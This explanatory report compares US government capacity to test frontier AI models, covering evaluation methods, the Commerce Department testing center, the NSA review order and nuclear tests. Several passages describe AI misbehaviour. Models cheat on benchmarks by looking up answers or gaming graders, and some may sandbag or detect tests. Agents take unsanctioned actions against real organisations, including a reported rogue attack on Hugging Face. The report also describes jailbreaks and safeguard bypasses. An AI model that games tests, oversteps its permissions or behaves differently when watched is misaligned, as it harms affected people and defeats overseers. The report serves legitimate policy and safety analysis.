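# State capacity for frontier model evaluation in China and the United States

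## What does a government need in order to test a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess or ranking search results, a general-purpose model can write software, answer biology questions and operate a computer. Because "frontier" is a relative term, the models it covers change every few months.

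Some governments worry that frontier models have, or will soon have, catastrophic capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass harm. The usual examples are advanced cyberattack, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and escape from human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. China was among the more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated advisers to the report.

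An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer releases the model. Developers run many such tests themselves, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave one reason in October 2024 for states to run them too, which is that state evaluators can draw on national-security knowledge. A company's engineers rarely know what a foreign intelligence service can already do without AI, so they lack the baseline for judging how much a model would add.

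### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

AISI's work in 2026 includes all three main kinds of evaluation. A capability test measures what a model can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated, well-secured company network without human help. A safeguard test measures how well a model's refusal training, filters and monitors withstand attempts to get past them. In February AISI published an automated method for producing "universal jailbreaks", reusable prompts that get past the defences of even the best-protected systems. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do of its own accord, such as deceiving its users or exceeding its instructions. In September AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

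A government needs more than one of these kinds of test, because misuse requires both a capable model and safeguards that fail, and loss of control requires both a capable model and a tendency to act against its overseers' wishes. A model that can write a working exploit but refuses nearly everyone who asks poses a different problem from a model that writes one for anybody. The difference shrinks when the developer publishes the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download, run and modify.

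Propensity tests are probably the hardest to trust, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent in a sealed test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may also be aware of a test without mentioning it. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States but not China.

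Besides testing a model's capabilities directly, evaluators can run an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. The method is still being developed, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a draft guide to it open for comment until 22 February 2027.

### One cyber evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks, and a government wants to know whether the model could break into a company's network on its own.

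The government first has to obtain the model. It can download an open-weight model, but it needs enough chips to run it. For a closed model, it needs the developer's consent or a law that compels access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model into black-box (the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers), grey-box (the evaluator also sees some internal signals) and white-box (the evaluator sees everything and can retrain the model). It also counts information and time as parts of access. AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations run past 20 working days. At this step, the government needs lawyers, as well as security good enough that a company will trust it with an unreleased product.

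The public version of the model would refuse many steps of an attack, and those refusals would hide what it can do. Evaluators therefore ask for a version with the relevant safeguards switched off, and they remove or bypass only what the developer has agreed to. OpenAI's models ran against Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI pointed out that the results do not show how the models perform with those safeguards on, as they are in public use.

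Evaluators also need tasks. A common cheap option is the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle from hacking competitions in which the player must find a secret string. To test whether a model can attack a whole network, evaluators need a cyber range, which AISI describes as a simulated network of machines, services and weaknesses that experts build and arrange into a chain of attack steps. AISI built its recent ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts took five months to build one range, Zero Energy, and that GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 attempts, once for about $50 of computing. The main expense was the people who know how intruders work, and the state will need them again for the next range.

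A government also needs to keep the AI agents it tests from acting outside the test range. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its test systems and says that work remains.

Once the range is ready, the evaluators begin elicitation, which means using tools, prompts, computing or training to bring out the most the model can do. They give the model hacking software, rewrite instructions that confuse it and let it reason for longer. If a test has many separate items, the International Network suggests dividing them before elicitation starts. Evaluators explore by hand on two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final run. Otherwise they may tune the model to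 the test. Elicitation requires engineers and a computing budget, and a short testing window severely limits it.

A model either reaches the end of a range or does not, but the result can vary between attempts, so a government needs statisticians and enough money to repeat the runs. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", an older AISI range with 32 steps. AISI reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since a standard 95 per cent interval around 3 in 10 extends from roughly 7 to 65 per cent.

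To act on a test score, a government needs a threshold to compare it with, such as "breaks into a well-secured network, unaided, in at least one attempt in ten". Setting the threshold requires knowledge of what attackers can already do, much of it secret, and a political judgement about how much risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking the judgements developers make about acceptable risk before a release. Governments may prefer to keep their own thresholds secret. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on American and Chinese AI agencies, explains that the US executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified cyber benchmark because a public one could reveal sensitive facts about cyber operations. Evaluators should set the threshold, public or secret, before they see the results.

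Finally, the evaluators report their results. The developer wants enough detail to repair the model, a minister wants a judgement, and outside researchers want the model version, the settings and the number of attempts so that they can check the work. None of these readers should receive instructions for an attack that others could reuse. Somebody then has to decide whether to delay the release, demand stronger safeguards, warn the operators of power grids or do nothing, and evaluators without legal powers can only advise on that decision.

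### Why scores come out too low or too high

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model's success at a task establishes a lower bound on its capability, but a failure does not establish an upper bound. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have failed to bring it out.

An evaluator with too little computing power can underestimate a model. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and evaluators usually cap how many a model may use per attempt. If the cap is 10 million and the model needs 40 million to get through a network, it scores zero. AISI found in 2026 that raising such caps changed both the capability it measured and how fast the frontier appeared to move. Clumsy prompts, missing tools and leftover refusals lower scores too, as does testing a copy of the model that its host has compressed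 or configured badly. Bengio and colleagues also identify sandbagging, in which a model does worse in a test than elsewhere. Researchers have observed this in experiments.

The amount of elicitation a government needs depends on which attackers it is worried about. A criminal gang might spend a few hundred dollars on elicitation and a foreign intelligence service far more, and the evaluator should try at least as hard as the attacker. This complicates comparisons between two countries, because a low score can result from either a weak model or an underfunded evaluator.

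Contamination has the opposite effect. Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, and if that text includes test questions and their answers, a model can recall an answer without having the skill. Suppose a model can truly solve a share *p* of a test's items and has memorised a share *c* of them, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. Its expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. If *p* is 40 per cent and *c* is 25 per cent, the model scores 55 per cent. A stronger model with a *p* of 80 per cent and the same *c* scores 85 per cent. The leak adds 15 points to the weaker model's score and 5 to the stronger one's, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 30. Contamination can thus make a lagging model look closer to the frontier than it is.

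A model can also cheat, for example by looking up the answers during the test. In late 2025 CAISI, as the US Commerce Department's testing center was then called, searched its own logs for cheating. On Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a challenge by looking up the solution online, and one for the company's older o3. On another test, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a specific software flaw. It sent the server an endless stream of random data instead, and the automatic grader counted this as a success. Successful cheating was rare on most of the center's benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. By July 2026 AISI was reporting cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

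Evaluators can cut off the model's internet access, read the transcripts and write new questions that they never publish. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme on these lines, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment. These measures cost money and make testing less open, because outsiders cannot inspect a secret test and have to take its quality on trust.

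### Six yardsticks

The imagined evaluation could have failed at any step because the state lacked something it needed. The United States and China can be compared on six such requirements.

A mandate is a formal instruction from someone in government to test for particular catastrophic capabilities. An office told to look for cyber risks may never test for loss of control. Staff and money determine how many models a body can test and how thoroughly. These can grow quickly. The first chair of the British institute recalled in an AISI post that the responsible department had one AI researcher in June 2023; within a year the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

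Access covers which models the evaluators can reach, how deeply, how long before release, and whether the developer can refuse. Method covers elicitation, protection against contamination and cheating, and statistics. Standards for these methods are new, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Publication covers what the evaluators let outsiders see. It also limits any comparison between states, since a state that tests in secret can look like one that does not test.

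Finally, a government needs the power to act on a test result by delaying a release, imposing conditions or withdrawing a model. Technical skill does not give it that power. Asia Society argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test models lack authority and the agencies with authority lack the specialised skill.

### The bodies in brief

In the United States, the Commerce Department's center at NIST leads unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models" under the June 2026 order. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has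 worked with the national laboratories since April 2024 to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator that clears generative AI services for public use. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, offers expertise in testing and standards. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory trains and evaluates large models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a research institute that has been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since 2025. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) links several Chinese institutions, including CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory,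 but runs no tests of its own.

Most of these organisations existed before governments began testing frontier models and took on the testing as an extra task. The table gives the dates of those that were founded for AI safety or testing. The 2023 date comes from EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and the Chinese dates come from Asia Society. NIST (2025) announced the center's first name change.

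| Date | Country | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | United States | AI Safety Institute (US AISI), within NIST |
| February 2025 | China | China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) |
| February 2025 | China | Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |
| June 2025 | United States | US AISI becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Autumn 2026 | United States | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

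## What is the US Commerce Department's testing center allowed to do?

The Commerce Department's center may test any model that a developer lends it or that it can download, and it may tell the developer and the rest of the government what it found. It cannot license a model, stop a release, or make a company hand over a model. These powers and limits have stayed the same under all three of the center's names, although its list of tasks has changed.

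### Three names and two mandates

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. In its announcement, the Commerce Department put the institute in charge of evaluating the most advanced models. The department also asked for standards on safety, security and testing, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and "known impacts". According to EA Crux Project, Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024, and by that December more than 280 organisations had joined the institute's consortium. The institute also ran a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart.

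President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A second order that week set up a process for undoing what agencies had done under Biden's order, the trade news site MeriTalk reported. The institute survived and narrowly escaped deep cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described an early draft press release under which the institute would keep "safety" in its name and have largely the same responsibilities.

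On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave CAISI six duties. NIST now lists the same six for CAISSI. The table compares them with the tasks set in 2023.

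| Task | US AISI (2023) | CAISI (June 2025) | CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate the most advanced models | Lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, under voluntary agreements | Same |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing | Voluntary standards, mainly on security; US dominance of international standards | Same |
| Adversaries' models | None | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors, malign influence | Same |
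| Work abroad | Cooperation with other countries | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation of US technology | Same |
| Everyday harms | Content authentication, "known impacts" | None | None |

Most of what Lutnick added concerns foreign competitors. The center now measures how capable adversaries' models are and how widely people adopt them. It also searches those models for backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider trigger harmful behaviour. The White House went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, asking the center to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Some of this work has little to do with catastrophe. Counting the companies that have switched to a Chinese model doesn't show whether that model could assist a weapons programme. The search for backdoors is more relevant, since a hidden trigger in software that helps run a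 power grid could cause mass harm.

Lutnick dropped content authentication and the "known impacts", which presumably meant harms such as biased decisions. The center kept its voluntary tests with developers and its work on standards, and it remained part of NIST.

The center's evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits nuclear weapons, which the Energy Department tests for, and loss of control. The words "such as" leave room for evaluating loss of control, but in 2025 many officials would have called that risk speculative rather than demonstrable.

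That objection became harder to make in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and tools. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who called the incident a "loss of control" and said it showed how urgent the center's mission was. A director could now defend testing for loss of control under the 2025 wording. The center, under its newest name, has also published work on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents during training and evaluation.

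### Did the 2025 change weaken safety work?

Robertson's *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* described the change as a shift of focus away from overall safety. But according to MeriTalk, Lutnick indicated that the center would not abandon safety concerns. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

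The two views are partly about different risks. People worried about discrimination or faked images did lose a federal office with a duty to study them, while those worried about catastrophic misuse got a mandate that names cyber, biological and chemical risks more plainly than the 2023 announcement did.

The technical work also seems to have continued. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a summer 2026 article in Transformer, cites two people familiar with the center who said it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety. That summer the center ran another joint exercise with the British institute.

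The administration's treatment of the center in 2026 is better evidence that the center was weakened. The White House removed its new director within days, senior officials made major decisions about models largely without it, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. The 2025 mandate did not require these actions, and a mandate that stressed safety throughout would not have prevented them.

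### The "Super Intelligence" order

The center's latest name follows an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", as far as the law permits. It applies to official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but doesn't change existing laws, according to the Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. Trump argued that "artificial" was the wrong word, saying "It's superior intelligence" (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

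The order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence as Title 15 of the US Code already defines it, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which includes ordinary spam filters. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. Some experts call the order's term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

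The definition may change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new one. The new definition would become law only if Congress passed it. Its wording may matter more than the name, because a definition that covered only very capable systems could affect which models count under future statutes.

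The renaming changed almost nothing for the center itself. The six duties on NIST's current page are nearly identical to the six from 2025. "SI" has replaced "AI" throughout, and "NIST staff" has replaced references to the Information Technology Laboratory, a NIST division. The center gained no powers, lost no duties, and was given no new category of risk to cover.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced within days of the order, could affect the center more. It is meant to coordinate federal policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Open Magazine, its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The Force is to coordinate the government's dealings with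 AI developers, while the center's mandate makes it industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. If the two disagree, the Force will probably prevail because it reports to the president.

### Technical teams and TRAINS

The center's publications show some of what its technical staff do. An Applied Systems team works on the science of measuring AI. NIST also lists work on AI agents, the statistics of language-model tests and monitoring models after release, along with assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, the center supports evaluations of AI that agencies may purchase. This gives it a little indirect influence over companies, which can ignore its advice but may not want to lose a federal customer.

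The center's engineers know how to get the most out of a model but cannot be experts in every weapon, so other agencies supply that knowledge through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 with the institute as chair. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to contribute experts, help develop new tests and take part in joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

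In a chemical-weapons test, for example, the center could obtain the model and run the questions, and a chemist from another agency could judge whether the answers would work. Without the chemist, the center might mistake a fluent but useless recipe for a dangerous one. The 2025 mandate still requires the center to develop and run evaluations with other agencies, and names Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. TRAINS gives the center more expertise for its tests but no authority over the companies whose models it tests.

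### An office without a statute

NIST develops measurement methods and standards and does not regulate companies. The center inside it exists because a Commerce Secretary created it. Secretary Lutnick remade it with a press statement, and a successor could remake it again or close it. Congress funds it each year, which implies some acceptance, but no law sets out its duties. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the center.

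The government can still act against a model by other means. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and cut off access to them. Although the center is part of that department, Transformer found that it had only a peripheral role. Its staff seem to have tested a model days before the block, and its director reportedly gave a briefing on what the model could do. The decision came out of a contest for influence over the president among Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence. The center also had a marginal role when the administration delayed and later approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

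More legal power might not have changed this. Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer judges it more influential within its own government than the American center is. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. An evaluator with such access can affect decisions without the power to issue orders, but the American center has so far had neither.

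### The director who lasted four days

Kelly left in February 2025. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the center's new director in April 2026. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job, but the White House forced him out four days later. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) attributes the removal to officials' concerns about his ties to Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with the company, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in March for refusing to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons.

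Chris Fall replaced Burns and was still in charge in the summer. Fall appears to lead the center today.

The episode could make recruitment harder, because candidates may hesitate to take a job they could lose within a week over a quarrel between the White House and their last employer. Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at one of the few companies that build them. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts the center needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested bringing them in for "tours of duty".

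### What Congress has done

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have established the center in law. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) has come closest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would write the center into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise funding through 2032. Obernolte proposed amendments to increase the funding and let the center hire technical experts without a cap, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. The bill was still pending in late July.

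The act would mostly let the center keep doing what it does now, while making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Developers could still refuse to cooperate. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with safety. The Energy Department already has supercomputers and experience with national security work.

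The Great American AI Act would change the center more. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June. It would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing the independent organisations that audit AI models. The center would still have no regulatory power over the models themselves. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

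The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Transformer judged that this provision left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, because most Democrats found it too broad. One safety group also told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

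Its sponsors have since tried to pass it in pieces. One piece, the FRONTIER Act, would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It reached the House in July. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems and pressed for a committee vote in September. There is no sign that the bill has passed either chamber.

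A rival House bill from the same week in July goes furthest. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as authorising the government to shut down or restrict risky models. No American evaluator has that power, and the bill looks unlikely to pass while Trump favours what he calls "tremendous self-regulation" by the industry. It also competes with dozens of AI bills that members of both chambers had introduced by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

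## What do the NSA and other US security agencies test?

The NSA and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) do most of their work on frontier models in secret. Outsiders know about the NSA's part only from a presidential order, a few remarks by officials and press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026. R&D World reported that he called off the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks phoned to argue that the order's 90-day review window would slow American companies in the race with China. The version he signed on 2 June has a window of up to 30 days.

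*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, puts a scheme for frontier models under the joint control of the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had 60 days to set up the following steps.

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
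2. The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still under development.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

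The 30 days in the text is a maximum, and the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Press reports often describe it as a wait before public release.

The Treasury must also run a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. CISA must issue directives on defending civilian federal systems and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. NIST has a smaller role, with the three lead agencies consulting the Commerce Secretary through its director. The order does not name NIST's testing center, although that center's job is to lead unclassified evaluations.

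Daniel Remler of the think tank CNAS called this omission "a mystery" in CNAS's annotated copy of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He worried that putting an intelligence agency at the center of the process could send the wrong message to allies considering American technology. But the NSA has the baseline knowledge of state attackers that companies lack.

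### A voluntary review

No developer has to submit a model for review. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* explains that the administration had no statute on which to base a mandatory review. Some coverage made the review sound compulsory. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) says the order "instructs the AI labs" that they have up to 30 days to submit their models, though it also calls the process voluntary.

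However, Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that developers can decline the program but not the NSA's designation. He added that the agency applies a benchmark companies can neither see nor contest.

Section 3(c) is also narrower than many summaries suggest. It specifies only that this part of the order creates no licensing power. Departments can still use powers they have under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

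### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, and the White House decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

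People briefed at those meetings described the contents to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, during which the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models in nearly final form, which makes the results more relevant to the public product but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

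The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. On the day of the meetings, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He also argued that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption. But a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, so testing before release matters more for it than for a closed one. Officials seem to have seen the problem, since they told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

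### What the NSA has tested

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies involved or disclose whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating. It also listed several possible meanings of "access", from using a company's ordinary service to running a copy of a model inside a government network.

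The NSA uses AI models as well as evaluating them. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA presumably learns a good deal about what Mythos can do from this work, but the purpose is to test the networks rather than the model, and Anthropic may learn nothing from it.

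Other security agencies also test AI that they plan to use. A presidential memorandum from June requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, for AI across the national security agencies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Such tests show whether a system is secure and reliable enough for soldiers and analysts, but not necessarily whether releasing the model would help a criminal.

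As of early December 2026, the NSA does not appear to have published any test results or lists of covered frontier models or participating companies. Most of the publicly documented government reviews from the summer involved other offices. The Commerce center tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Google announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but did not make clear who tested it.

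*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a much larger role for the agency. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name his sources or the models, some of which could be the Anthropic and OpenAI models whose delays were already public.

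One warning came from AI companies rather than from a government test. VandeHei also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce center about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration then asked the companies to pause that work. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, the NSA did not say whether it had made such a request. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but said these posed no immediate threat.

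### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Its main leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the Force is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations.

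The Force is connected to testing through Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, though nothing in the announcement made the Force itself an evaluator. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly" influenced Trump's choice of Clayton. Bessent is also a member, so the Force includes senior officials responsible for two of the three agencies that lead the work under the June order. It could therefore settle disputes among the agencies, or decide what to do about an alarming test result, without employing any testers.

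### The nuclear tests

The NNSA, which looks after the nuclear stockpile, has more reason than any other agency to test models itself, and has tested Anthropic's since April 2024. American law makes most information about nuclear weapon design secret, so a company's staff cannot write the hardest questions and often could not recognise a dangerous answer, but experts from the NNSA and the national laboratories can do both.

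The results of those tests are secret, but they led to a safeguard that Anthropic described publicly in August 2025. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which sorts conversations automatically. The classifier sorted 96 per cent of conversations correctly in preliminary tests, and Anthropic began running it on its users' traffic.

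The method lets the government share the benefit of secret knowledge without revealing it. However, 96 per cent accuracy in a preliminary test is weak evidence of how the filter will perform among millions of real users, nearly all of them harmless. Suppose 1 in 100,000 nuclear-related conversations is dangerous and the filter misclassifies 4 per cent of dangerous conversations and 4 per cent of harmless ones. Among a million such conversations, it would catch nine or ten of the ten dangerous ones but also flag about 40,000 harmless ones for review. In practice the two error rates may differ, and the rate of false alarms matters far more than overall accuracy.

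### Can Washington stop a release?

No statute gives an American official a general power to block AI models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department caused two of them to become unavailable worldwide for 18 days.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on the evening of 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models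 for everyone.

Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If this is right, blocking Fable kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it named models that others could test.

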